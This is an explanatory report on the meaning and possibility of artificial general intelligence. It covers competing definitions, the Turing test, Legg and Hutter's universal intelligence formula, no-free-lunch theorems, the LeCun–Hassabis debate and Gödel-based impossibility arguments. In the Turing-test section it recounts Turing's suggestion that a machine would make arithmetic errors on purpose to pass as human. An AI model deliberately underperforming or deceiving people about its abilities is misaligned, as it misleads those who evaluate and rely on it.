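# Whether machine intelligence can be fully general, and how it would differ from human thinking

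## What "general" and "human-like" intelligence mean

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do, or learn to do, a very wide range of intellectual tasks, usually judged against the range humans can do. Definitions differ, and discussions of AGI tend to confuse the question of whether a machine could be generally intelligent with the question of whether such a machine would think as people do.

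A machine could be general or narrow, and human-like or not, and all four combinations make sense. A faithful simulation of a whole human brain would be as general as people are and would think as they do. A program that only reproduced the subtraction mistakes of eight-year-olds would be human-like and narrow. A pocket calculator is narrow and works nothing like a person doing sums. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may be general and unlike us, if Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, is right about them. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, that Agüera y Arcas regards even the early LLMs as general but sees no clean separation in them between language and reasoning. People do have that separation, since brain damage can take away someone's speech without affecting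 their ability to play chess or do mathematics.

### Narrow AI and large language models

Narrow AI works in only one domain. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could only play chess. A system's skill is separate from its breadth. Musser describes calculators as superhuman but narrow, and the first LLMs as general even though they were barely articulate.

Even so, people often treat success at a narrow task as progress towards general intelligence. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) calls this the "first-step fallacy", a term it takes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The comparison fits Deep Blue, whose methods did not carry over to other kinds of work, better than it fits LLMs, which gained many abilities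 from one training task.

That task is predicting text. An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers collect an enormous body of writing and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training software then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Continuing a physics textbook or a detective story well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world.

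After this first stage, which developers call pretraining, the network only continues text. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings, so that it follows instructions. They train many recent models to write out intermediate steps before answering, and call these reasoning models. When someone uses the system, software picks a token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The text of a conversation affects the next reply, but in ordinary use it doesn't change the numbers inside the network.

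Most products also wrap the model in a harness, which is software that controls the model's input, memory and access to tools such as a web browser or a calculator. An agent is a system of this kind that plans, uses tools and revises its work over many steps. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators test the whole system rather than the model alone. They concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as though a person became more intelligent when given a calculator.

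### From the imitation game to AGI

The mathematician Alan Turing encountered the problem of definitions in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Most later versions of this "Turing test" ask the interrogator to tell a machine from a person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 met that mark in a 2025 experiment.

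Turing's imitation game tests breadth, since the interrogator may ask about sonnets, sums or chess, but it also tests how closely a machine resembles a person. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about thirty seconds the reply is 105,621, which is a hundred too low. Turing later explains that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because accuracy would give it away. He acknowledged the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not worry us if some machine can play the game well. Passing is therefore some evidence of intelligence, but a machine may fail only because it is unlike a person.

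The term AGI is much younger. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, for systems that would rival the brain and could replace human intelligence in almost any operation, but few people noticed. In an August 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in "2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities and wanted a better title than "Real AI". Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". (Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date the suggestion to 2001.) Goertzel did not want "strong AI", partly because it implied that other people's systems were weak and partly because philosophers already used the phrase for a claim about whether machines have minds. He liked that the new name echoed the "g factor", the general factor that IQ tests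 are supposed to measure. He also granted that no real-world intelligence would ever be totally general.

For some years, a small group of researchers outside the mainstream used the term AGI to describe their work. Its meaning has drifted since companies adopted it, and Musser quotes Agüera y Arcas complaining that many people now use it to mean superhuman intelligence or consciousness.

### Sorting the definitions

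Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort the definitions by capability and scope. Capability is whether a system must already be able to do tasks or must be able to learn them. Scope is the range of tasks: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything humans can do that is important. "Anything important" is neither wider nor narrower than "anything humans can do", because it includes useful tasks that no person can do and excludes trivial ones that everybody can.

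Six definitions show the range of meanings. Legg and Marcus Hutter defined universal intelligence in 2007, François Chollet proposed a measure of intelligence in 2019, and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues drew on the psychology of mental testing for their 2025 definition. Goertzel and Pennachin's book and OpenAI's charter each give their own definition. Goldfeder and colleagues would like to replace AGI as a goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence. The placements below are based on each definition's wording.

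| Definition | What the system must manage | Do or learn | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Do | Anything computable |
| Goertzel and Pennachin's book | Solve varied complex problems, and learn to solve new ones | Both | Open, with no reference to humans |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | Adapt to beat people at any human task, and adapt to useful tasks beyond them | Learn | Anything humans can do, plus other things of use |
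| Chollet | Acquire new skills efficiently | Learn | Roughly what humans can do |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Do | Cognitive tasks humans can do |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Do | What humans do that matters |

"Computable" here means that a computer program could in principle simulate the environment. This report follows Goldfeder and colleagues in placing universal intelligence under "do", but that placement is open to question. Legg and Hutter's agent does not know in advance which environment it faces, so it can succeed across all of them only by learning as it goes.

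Definitions based on doing and definitions based on learning can classify the same system differently. A system with fixed knowledge that performed every existing job better than people do would meet OpenAI's definition, but it would fail a learning definition as soon as a new trade appeared. A healthy infant would meet a learning definition but not OpenAI's. Goldfeder and colleagues favour learning because an evaluator can measure how quickly a system picks up a new task, whereas tests of doing need an ever-growing list of benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). This advantage seems smaller than they suggest, since somebody must still choose which new tasks to time. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that definitions by breadth of tasks ignore the resources the performance requires, and that definitions by transfer to new tasks invoke learning without specifying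 how it works. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that human intelligence is not general, a claim discussed in the next section. They leave out subjective experience, another possible axis, because it offers no falsifiable test.

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) applied five families of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under the task-performance definition but failed under the psychometric, skill-acquisition and capability-level definitions. Under the economic definition, it could not be settled without evidence that AI was replacing labour. The individual results are provisional because one person did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and newer systems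 may change them. The disagreement between the definitions is more likely to last, since they measure different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent dispute about when AGI will arrive to differences in definition.

### Three senses of "human-like"

"Human-like" can refer to a level of performance, a pattern of successes and errors, or an inner process. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, use "human-level" only for performance. A machine is human-level on a task when it scores at least as well as people, whatever its method. Exam results and most benchmarks measure only this. Burnell and colleagues propose ranking a system against a sample of adults on ten mental faculties, and they acknowledge that their scheme is designed to measure what the system accomplishes,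 not how.

Two solvers with equal scores may fail on entirely different questions. Researchers in machine vision measure this with error consistency, a statistic that *Beyond accuracy* (2020) applied to people and neural networks. It takes the share of items on which two solvers are both right or both wrong, subtracts the share expected by chance, and divides by the largest possible margin over chance. As *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) points out, two solvers that are each right 95 per cent of the time will agree on at least 90 per cent of items even if they never make the same mistake. Chance alone would give 90.5 per cent (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so two such solvers with no mistakes in common would have an error consistency slightly below zero. Solvers that failed on exactly the same items would score 1. The vision models in *LAION-C* (2025)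 scored between 0.15 and 0.45 against people, so their errors overlapped somewhat with people's but still differed a great deal.

When a question has no objectively correct answer, a perfect score can be evidence that a machine is not human-like. Ying and colleagues took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks, on subjects such as irony, moral judgement and social support, and tested them on 117 people. On average, participants agreed with the official answers 69.7 per cent of the time. On the social-support items they agreed only 45 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so a machine with full marks on that test would answer differently from most people.

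The pattern of errors matters because we use it to predict how other people will perform. Someone who can do hard algebra can almost certainly count, and we rely on such regularities without noticing. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) warns that when a system lacks the processes behind human performance, we badly misjudge how its behaviour will carry over from one task to another. Experiments that give people and machines the same problems and compare their mistakes help show whether a machine is human-like in this sense.

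Likeness of process is harder to establish than likeness of behaviour. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) starts from a distinction made by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also produce them by the same step-by-step procedure, built from the same basic operations. Passing the Turing test or fitting human data well shows only weak equivalence. Centaur, a language model further trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments, predicts people's choices on new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But it often still matches those choices when experimenters delete the task instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it does not use the meaning of the instructions. *Taming the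 Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring a human-like mechanism from human-level behaviour. This inference is invalid because many different mechanisms can produce the same answers.

How finely one describes the process also matters. By Pylyshyn's standard, no LLM is likely to match a brain, and Richardson and colleagues think it doesn't have to. Their coarser standard has seven features, including repeated trial and revision, tolerance of uncertainty and answerability to others. They also find the underlying cycle of trial, resistance and revision in honeybee swarms choosing a nest site. So a claim that a machine "thinks like a person" means little until its author says at what level of detail the two are supposed to match.

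The mistakes two systems make are evidence about whether they use the same process. If they ran the same procedure on the same knowledge, they would make the same mistakes, apart from random slips. Consistently different mistakes are therefore evidence against a shared process, provided that both systems had the same information and a fair chance to show what they could do. Similar mistakes are weaker evidence for a shared process, because a model trained on human writing may reproduce human errors without reproducing their causes. To find out whether the causes are the same, researchers have to look inside the model or change something in it and watch the effect.

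## How general any finite mind can be

Most definitions of AGI measure breadth against people, which raises the question of how broad human intelligence is. Answering it requires a range of tasks that isn't based on people. The best-known one comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which reduced experts' definitions of human intelligence to one idea, the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment, and turned it into a formula.

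### The universal intelligence formula

Legg and Hutter picture every task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The agent, which could be a program, a dog or a person pressing buttons, takes an action. The environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. A good agent guesses one head every time, unless the results begin to suggest that the coins are biased. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

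Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could simulate.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment. Legg and Hutter cap it at 1 to keep it finite. They use an expected value because a good choice can turn out badly. As an example, they imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" For twelve rounds, a player who answers yes gets the money, but in the thirteenth the man shoots anyone who answers yes. They argue that yes was still the intelligent answer, and that anyone who survived by failing to notice the pattern was merely lucky.

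K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a string of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string will print it. The term 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about a millionth.

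Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because equal weights cannot be spread over infinitely many environments. They give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests rely on the same principle when they treat 10 as the correct continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58, which would be marked wrong.

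To see how the sum works, suppose there were only three environments, whose shortest programs are 2, 3 and 5 bits long, which gives them weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A generalist that earned rewards of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 would score 0.2 + 0.075 + 0.003, or about 0.28. A specialist that earned nothing in the first two and a perfect 1 in the third would score only about 0.03.

Deep Blue is such a specialist. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter place it below a very simple program that records its observations, actions and rewards in a table and usually repeats whatever has brought the best rewards. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, is at the top of their scale. It considers every environment consistent with its experience, treats simpler ones as more likely, and takes the action with the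 highest expected reward.

Even this ideal agent, AIXI, would be a poor choice for many jobs, because universal competence means starting with almost no knowledge of any particular world. For example, a car would be unsafe to ride in while AIXI was learning to drive it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents with built-in knowledge of Earth would do better here.

### Why the score has no fixed value

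Nobody can calculate K exactly. Finding the shortest program for something means ruling out every shorter one, but some programs run for ever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. A practical test therefore has to replace K with something computable, such as a measure that also counts a program's running time, and try the agent on a sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) addressed this problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

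A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter fix by choosing a "reference machine", an idealised computer that runs the programs. Switching machines changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two. Such a constant is harmless for many purposes, but K is an exponent in this formula, so a 100-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or more than a million trillion trillion.

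A reference machine can be designed so that the one-bit program "0" produces the whole game of chess, while any program that begins with "1" runs as usual. This machine can still compute anything, but chess now carries half of the total weight, so Deep Blue now scores higher than the simple learner.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine, and called Hutter's own measure "entirely subjective". Their argument starts with the first action taken by AIXI when it is built for one reference machine. One can then choose a second machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to maximum reward forever. Measured on the second machine, the same AIXI scores close to 0, and any agent that starts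 with a different action scores close to 1. They also proved that for any computable strategy, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score very close to the maximum.

These machines are contrived, and Legg and Hutter had expected simple reference machines to rank highly capable agents in much the same order. They may be right, but the claim needs a principled account of which machines are simple. Leike and Hutter describe one serious attempt, by Markus Müller, which failed because the calculation meant to identify the natural machines has no solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that justifies the weights. Although Legg and Hutter's formula clearly defines "general across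 everything computable", it doesn't rank minds neutrally.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Counting all tasks equally avoids favouring some over others, but in the 1990s David Wolpert proved that it also makes all learners equally good. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states the result for problems with two possible labels: averaged over all of them, every learner gets 50 per cent of unseen examples right.

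An example with three mushrooms shows why. Mushrooms A, B and C are each labeled 1 if edible and 0 if poisonous, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible ways to label them. A learner sees the labels of A and B and must guess the label of C.

| Labels seen for A, B | Labellings still possible for A, B, C | Guess C = 0 is right for | Guess C = 1 is right for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000 and 001 | 000 | 001 |
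| 0, 1 | 010 and 011 | 010 | 011 |
| 1, 0 | 100 and 101 | 100 | 101 |
| 1, 1 | 110 and 111 | 110 | 111 |

Whatever the learner has seen, two labellings remain, and any guess about C is right for exactly one of them. A learner that expects C to resemble two edible mushrooms does no better than one that expects the opposite. More data would not help, because every unseen mushroom would still be edible in exactly half of the remaining labellings.

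The tie depends on counting the eight labellings equally. Suppose instead that mushrooms in the same wood tend to be alike, so that 000 and 111 each turn up three times as often as any other labelling. After seeing two edible mushrooms, the learner that expects the third to be edible too is right 75 per cent of the time, and the other learner 25 per cent. Researchers call a built-in preference for some answers over others an inductive bias. A learner needs one to do better than chance, but the bias helps only if it fits the learner's environment.

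A similar theorem covers searching for the best option, such as the highest point in a landscape. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact condition under which all search methods perform equally well on average. Each landscape must be as likely as any other made by shuffling its heights among its locations. Real landscapes have slopes that a climber can follow, and Igel and Toussaint conclude that practical problems are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

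### How few functions a brain can represent

A separate limit comes from the number of possible functions. A Boolean function takes n yes-or-no inputs and returns yes or no. There are 2^n combinations of inputs, and a function can return either value for each, so there are 2^(2^n) functions. Three inputs allow 256 functions and five allow more than four billion. Nine allow about 10^154, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

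A ten-by-ten grid of black and white squares has 100 inputs, and there are 2^(2^100) ways to sort such pictures into two classes. If a full description of a brain takes 10^18 bits, a generous estimate that allows a thousand bits for each of a quadrillion connections, then at most 2^(10^18) different brains are possible. Even if each brain sorted the pictures by a different rule, together they would cover less than one rule in 2^(10^30).

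The same arithmetic applies to a data centre. It limits every finite mind, unlike the claimed proofs that machines in particular cannot be generally intelligent. But almost all of the missing rules have no pattern, so the only way to state one is to list the answer for every picture, and it is hard to think of a use for a mind that had mastered them. Patterns are rare, and Goldblum and colleagues show that at most one string of bits in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than the string itself.

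### LeCun against Hassabis

These results formed the background to a public argument in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. As The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, where he said computers beat us because we lack the memory and speed to search the tree of possible moves.

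Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, but wrote that a general system can in theory learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He called both the human brain and AI foundation models (large models, such as LLMs, that serve as a base for many uses) "approximate Turing Machines". A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. Hassabis also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, let alone science and the Boeing 747.

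LeCun gave a fuller answer in a February 2026 paper with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. They say that people call humans general because an ordinary educated adult can do many things and because humanity as a whole seems able to specialise in any task. They think both reasons are circular, because people define generality by what humans do and then find that humans have it. In their view, evolution made us good at what survival required and left us unable to notice what we are bad at. They cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for us are easy for computers, and vice versa.

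Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever. They argue that he is good at chess only by human standards, since a program that plays far better is not hard to write. Other animals also outdo us at tasks such as echolocation. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are approximately Turing-complete (able to run any program), but say that it would make little difference even if they were. With finite memory, time and attention, a person can handle only a tiny share of possible problems and represent an "infinitesimal fraction" of possible functions.

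For this reason, they argue that the field should aim for superhuman adaptable intelligence rather than AGI. They write that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry, and they expect specialized systems to outperform general ones.

### Testing the two positions

The counting argument supports LeCun, since no brain covers more than a tiny share of all possible functions. Hassabis did not claim otherwise. Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, had made a similar point in 2007, when he and Hutter called the human brain "quite specialised" because so much of it processes signals from human senses. They also wondered whether some learning algorithms might have higher universal intelligence than people.

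The no-free-lunch theorem is much weaker support for LeCun's side. Goldfeder and colleagues use it to argue that Legg and Hutter's goal of competence in every computable environment is not feasible. But Legg and Hutter had already answered this objection by noting that the theorem assumes all problems count equally, while their formula weights them unequally. Goldblum and colleagues go further, saying that these theorems "should play no part" in debates about which biases to build into a learner, since real data look nothing like a uniform sample of all possible data.

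Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained a network designed for photographs to classify the rows. The network did well, although the images had no spatial structure for it to use. They also measured the probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave to number sequences, and found that it fell exponentially as the formula behind a sequence grew more complex. Even untrained language models, with their internal numbers set at random, gave higher probabilities to simple repeating sequences. The researchers conclude that real-world problems tend to be simple in the same broad way and that neural networks are biased towards simple answers, so one kind of learner can work in many fields.

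Goldfeder and colleagues have a second argument, which does not need the theorem. If a system divides a finite supply of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share falls to zero, while a specialist can use all its energy on one. But this assumes that each task needs its own share. Someone who learns to read for history lessons doesn't have to learn again for chemistry. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that tasks with a shared structure can help one another, though they stress the opposite effect, "negative transfer", in which training on one task damages performance on another. They also count large models that send different inputs to different internal parts as examples of specialisation. That seems to weaken their case against generalists considerably, because a system that predicted protein structures with one part and folded laundry with another would still be one system that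 did both.

Chess is also weaker evidence than either man suggests. Carlsen's losses to computers show that human skill at chess has a low ceiling, but they don't measure the breadth of human intelligence. Carlsen could learn bridge or bookkeeping, which a chess engine could not. Hassabis's reply that humans invented chess is better evidence of breadth, but inventing games is something humans already do, so it can't show how well we would do on tasks unlike any we have met.

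Hassabis's claim about Turing machines needs the most qualification. People can run any program in one sense, since they can follow any set of instructions with pencil and paper. Carlsen could work through a chess engine's calculations by hand, but at one position a minute, a million positions would take him almost two years without sleep. The claim is doubtful for AI models on their own. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, do a limited amount of computation for each input. Writing out intermediate steps doesn't make transformers Turing-complete, they add, because the text a transformer can take in at once is finite. A harness that gives a model external memory could ease that limit.

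A machine that can run any program cannot necessarily learn one. A new laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but it learns nothing until somebody installs software that learns. Even a hopeless learner may be able to learn anything "given enough time". For example, a learner that tries every possible program in order of length until one fits its data will eventually find any computable rule. But finding a 100-bit rule could mean trying about 2^100 programs, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion programs a second. A system that can learn anything in principle may therefore learn nothing in a lifetime, which is the period that matters to an employer or an evaluator.

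### What they disagree about

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines a model's generality as its expected performance over a chosen distribution of tasks. On that definition, how general a mind is depends on which tasks count and how much. If all functions count equally, no learner does better than chance on unseen cases. If simple environments count for more, learners' scores differ, but their rankings change with the reference machine used to measure simplicity. If the tasks are those that people do or might want done, humans score very well, partly because humans chose the tasks.

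LeCun meant something close to the first of these distributions and Hassabis the last, so much of their disagreement is about what "general" means. Both accept that finite minds must specialise and that people can learn a remarkable range of things. Superhuman adaptable intelligence resembles what many people mean by AGI, since one system that could learn to beat humans at every human task would be general by most definitions based on learning. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that terms matter when they name a whole field's goal, and that a field aiming to copy humans may neglect useful work that humans can't do. That is a fair reason to choose goals carefully, but it doesn't show that human-range generality is unattainable or would be a small achievement.

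LeCun and Hassabis also agree about more of the technology than their exchange on X suggested. In January, Fortune (2026) reported from Davos that both men had said LLMs were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis thought existing systems were "nowhere near" AGI. They disagree about what would be enough to get there and how long it would take. LeCun and his co-authors want systems that learn a compact model of how the world changes and use it to plan. They argue that when a model predicts one token at a time, its errors build up as the output gets longer. Hassabis puts foundation models in the same class as the brain, and The Decoder later reported that he thought AGI was possible within five years.

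The other real disagreement is about how much structure useful tasks share. If they share a great deal, training on many of them should make a system quicker to learn the next, and one generalist could come close to matching a collection of specialists with fewer resources. Dhar and colleagues offer some theoretical support for this. They argue that learning n related tasks together tightens the guarantee on future performance by a factor of about √n, so a hundred tasks would make it ten times tighter. If useful tasks share little, negative transfer will dominate and specialists will stay ahead. The theorems can't be used to settle which is true, because the answer depends on the world. To find out, researchers would have to compare how much experience a generalist and a specialist each need to master an unfamiliar task.

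## Claimed proofs that general machine intelligence is impossible

The limits in the previous section apply to every finite mind, including human ones. Several authors claim to have proved that machines cannot have general intelligence even though people do. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts sceptical arguments by the type of obstacle involved. Human-level language might be impossible for any computer, or possible but too slow for any computer to finish. A fast program might exist, but learning it might take more data than anyone could collect. The network might be too simple to represent the program, or language might not be a computation at all. Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many of these arguments are really claims about learning, even when they seem to be about something else.

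### Lucas and Penrose on Gödel's theorem

The oldest argument uses a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a program can check every proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed how to write a formula, G, that means "This formula is unprovable in the system". If the system could prove G, it could also check that proof and so prove that G is provable, which contradicts G. A consistent system that includes basic arithmetic therefore cannot prove G, which is what G means, so G is true. Adding G as an axiom only produces a larger system with an unprovable formula of its own.

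Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, turned this into an argument about minds:

1. Every machine is a concrete instance of a formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a formula that it cannot prove.
3. We can see that the formula is true.
4. So no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose later developed a variant of Lucas's argument, which Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* sets out in steps. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. She knows that her reasoning is sound, so she knows that F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that she is F. She therefore knows that the Gödel formula of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that formula, so F does not capture all of her reasoning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's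 *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains that if Lucas is right, the mind is not a computer and nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people, even in principle.

The argument depends on how people "see" that G is true. Gödel proved only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the system can usually prove this conditional too. To conclude that G itself is true, a person must also know that the system is consistent. That may be reasonable for a textbook system of arithmetic. But if the system captures all of a person's own reasoning, the person would have to know that this reasoning never leads to a contradiction. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) traces to Turing the core reply that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound.

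There is plenty of evidence that human reasoning is inconsistent. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, cites experiments in which a third of participants misjudged magnitudes by roughly 30,000 per cent, and notes that Gödel, Turing and Einstein all made mathematical errors in their research. A formal system that contains even one contradiction can prove anything, including 0 = 1. A defender of Lucas might reply that slips are not part of a person's real reasoning, just as a player's blunders are not part of the rules of chess, but careful reasoning can also be inconsistent. Gottlob Frege spent years building a system of logic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

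Machines can be fallible too. A chatbot contradicts itself even though it runs on exact arithmetic. Its statements are therefore not the theorems of a consistent system, so Gödel's theorem does not prevent it from asserting G. People also have similar limits. A well-known reply to Lucas uses the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", which everyone except Lucas can consistently assert.

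Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. In Charlesworth's paraphrase, either no program can accurately simulate the human mind, or there is some truth of arithmetic that the human mind cannot master. Charlesworth objects that even this conclusion assumes infallible reasoners. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, agrees with Gödel that the theorems alone do not show that minds aren't machines.

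Panigrahy and Sharan prove a more limited result by stating the missing assumption. They consider an AI system that examines programs and reports whether they always finish, or answers "don't know". The system is accurate if its answers are never wrong, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. Their proof uses a program that asks the system whether the program itself finishes, runs for ever if the answer is "it finishes", and stops otherwise. An accurate system cannot answer "it finishes", because the program would then run for ever. The program therefore stops, and anyone who trusts the system can prove this, although the system can never give that answer. So no system can be accurate, trusted and able to solve every problem that people provably can. The theorem does not apply to people or to machines that make occasional mistakes.

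### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends the thesis of their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that AGI is mathematically impossible. They accept that thinking is entirely physical. They argue that computers need mathematical models because every algorithm implements one, and that human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings. They define a complex system as one that evolves, stays out of equilibrium, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. In their view, mathematics can model such systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes, so no program can reproduce their behaviour.

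The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from Ole Peters, who studies ergodicity in economics. In each round, a coin toss multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average across many players grows by 5 per cent a round, so if each starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,000. But a player who gets 50 heads and 50 tails ends up with about 52 cents.

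Machine learning also depends on the future resembling the past. Training reduces a system's average error on a sample of cases, and the usual guarantees that error will stay low on new cases hold only if those cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings keep changing, so no sample is adequate and good results in training don't guarantee good results later.

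However, the lack of a guarantee of success doesn't prove that a machine must fail. For example, Peters's game isn't ergodic, but a very short program can simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the example is too simple to generalise to real complex systems, which lack the recurrent patterns that a model needs. But brains couldn't cope with a world without recurrent patterns either, and Landgrebe and Smith say that brains respond adequately to such processes "without any preparation". If a brain can do this without a complete model of its surroundings, a machine may not need one either.

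To rule out AGI, Landgrebe and Smith would also have to show that general intelligence requires a model with some minimum accuracy, and that no model people could ever obtain will reach it. They accept that partial models of complex systems exist, and give LLMs as an example. Approximate models can work well. Weather forecasters cannot track every molecule of air, but their models predict tomorrow's rain well. Landgrebe and Smith would also have to specify what the model must be accurate about. Two intelligent people often act differently in the same situation, and neither is a faithful model of the other. A machine would only have to act well, which is much less demanding than predicting a particular person's next move.

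They argue that the whole system is required because even partial disturbances, such as those caused by psychoactive drugs, impair the brain. But people keep their general intelligence after a glass of wine, and can keep much of it even after losing their speech to brain damage. Brains evidently tolerate some inaccuracy in their workings.

### The argument from physics

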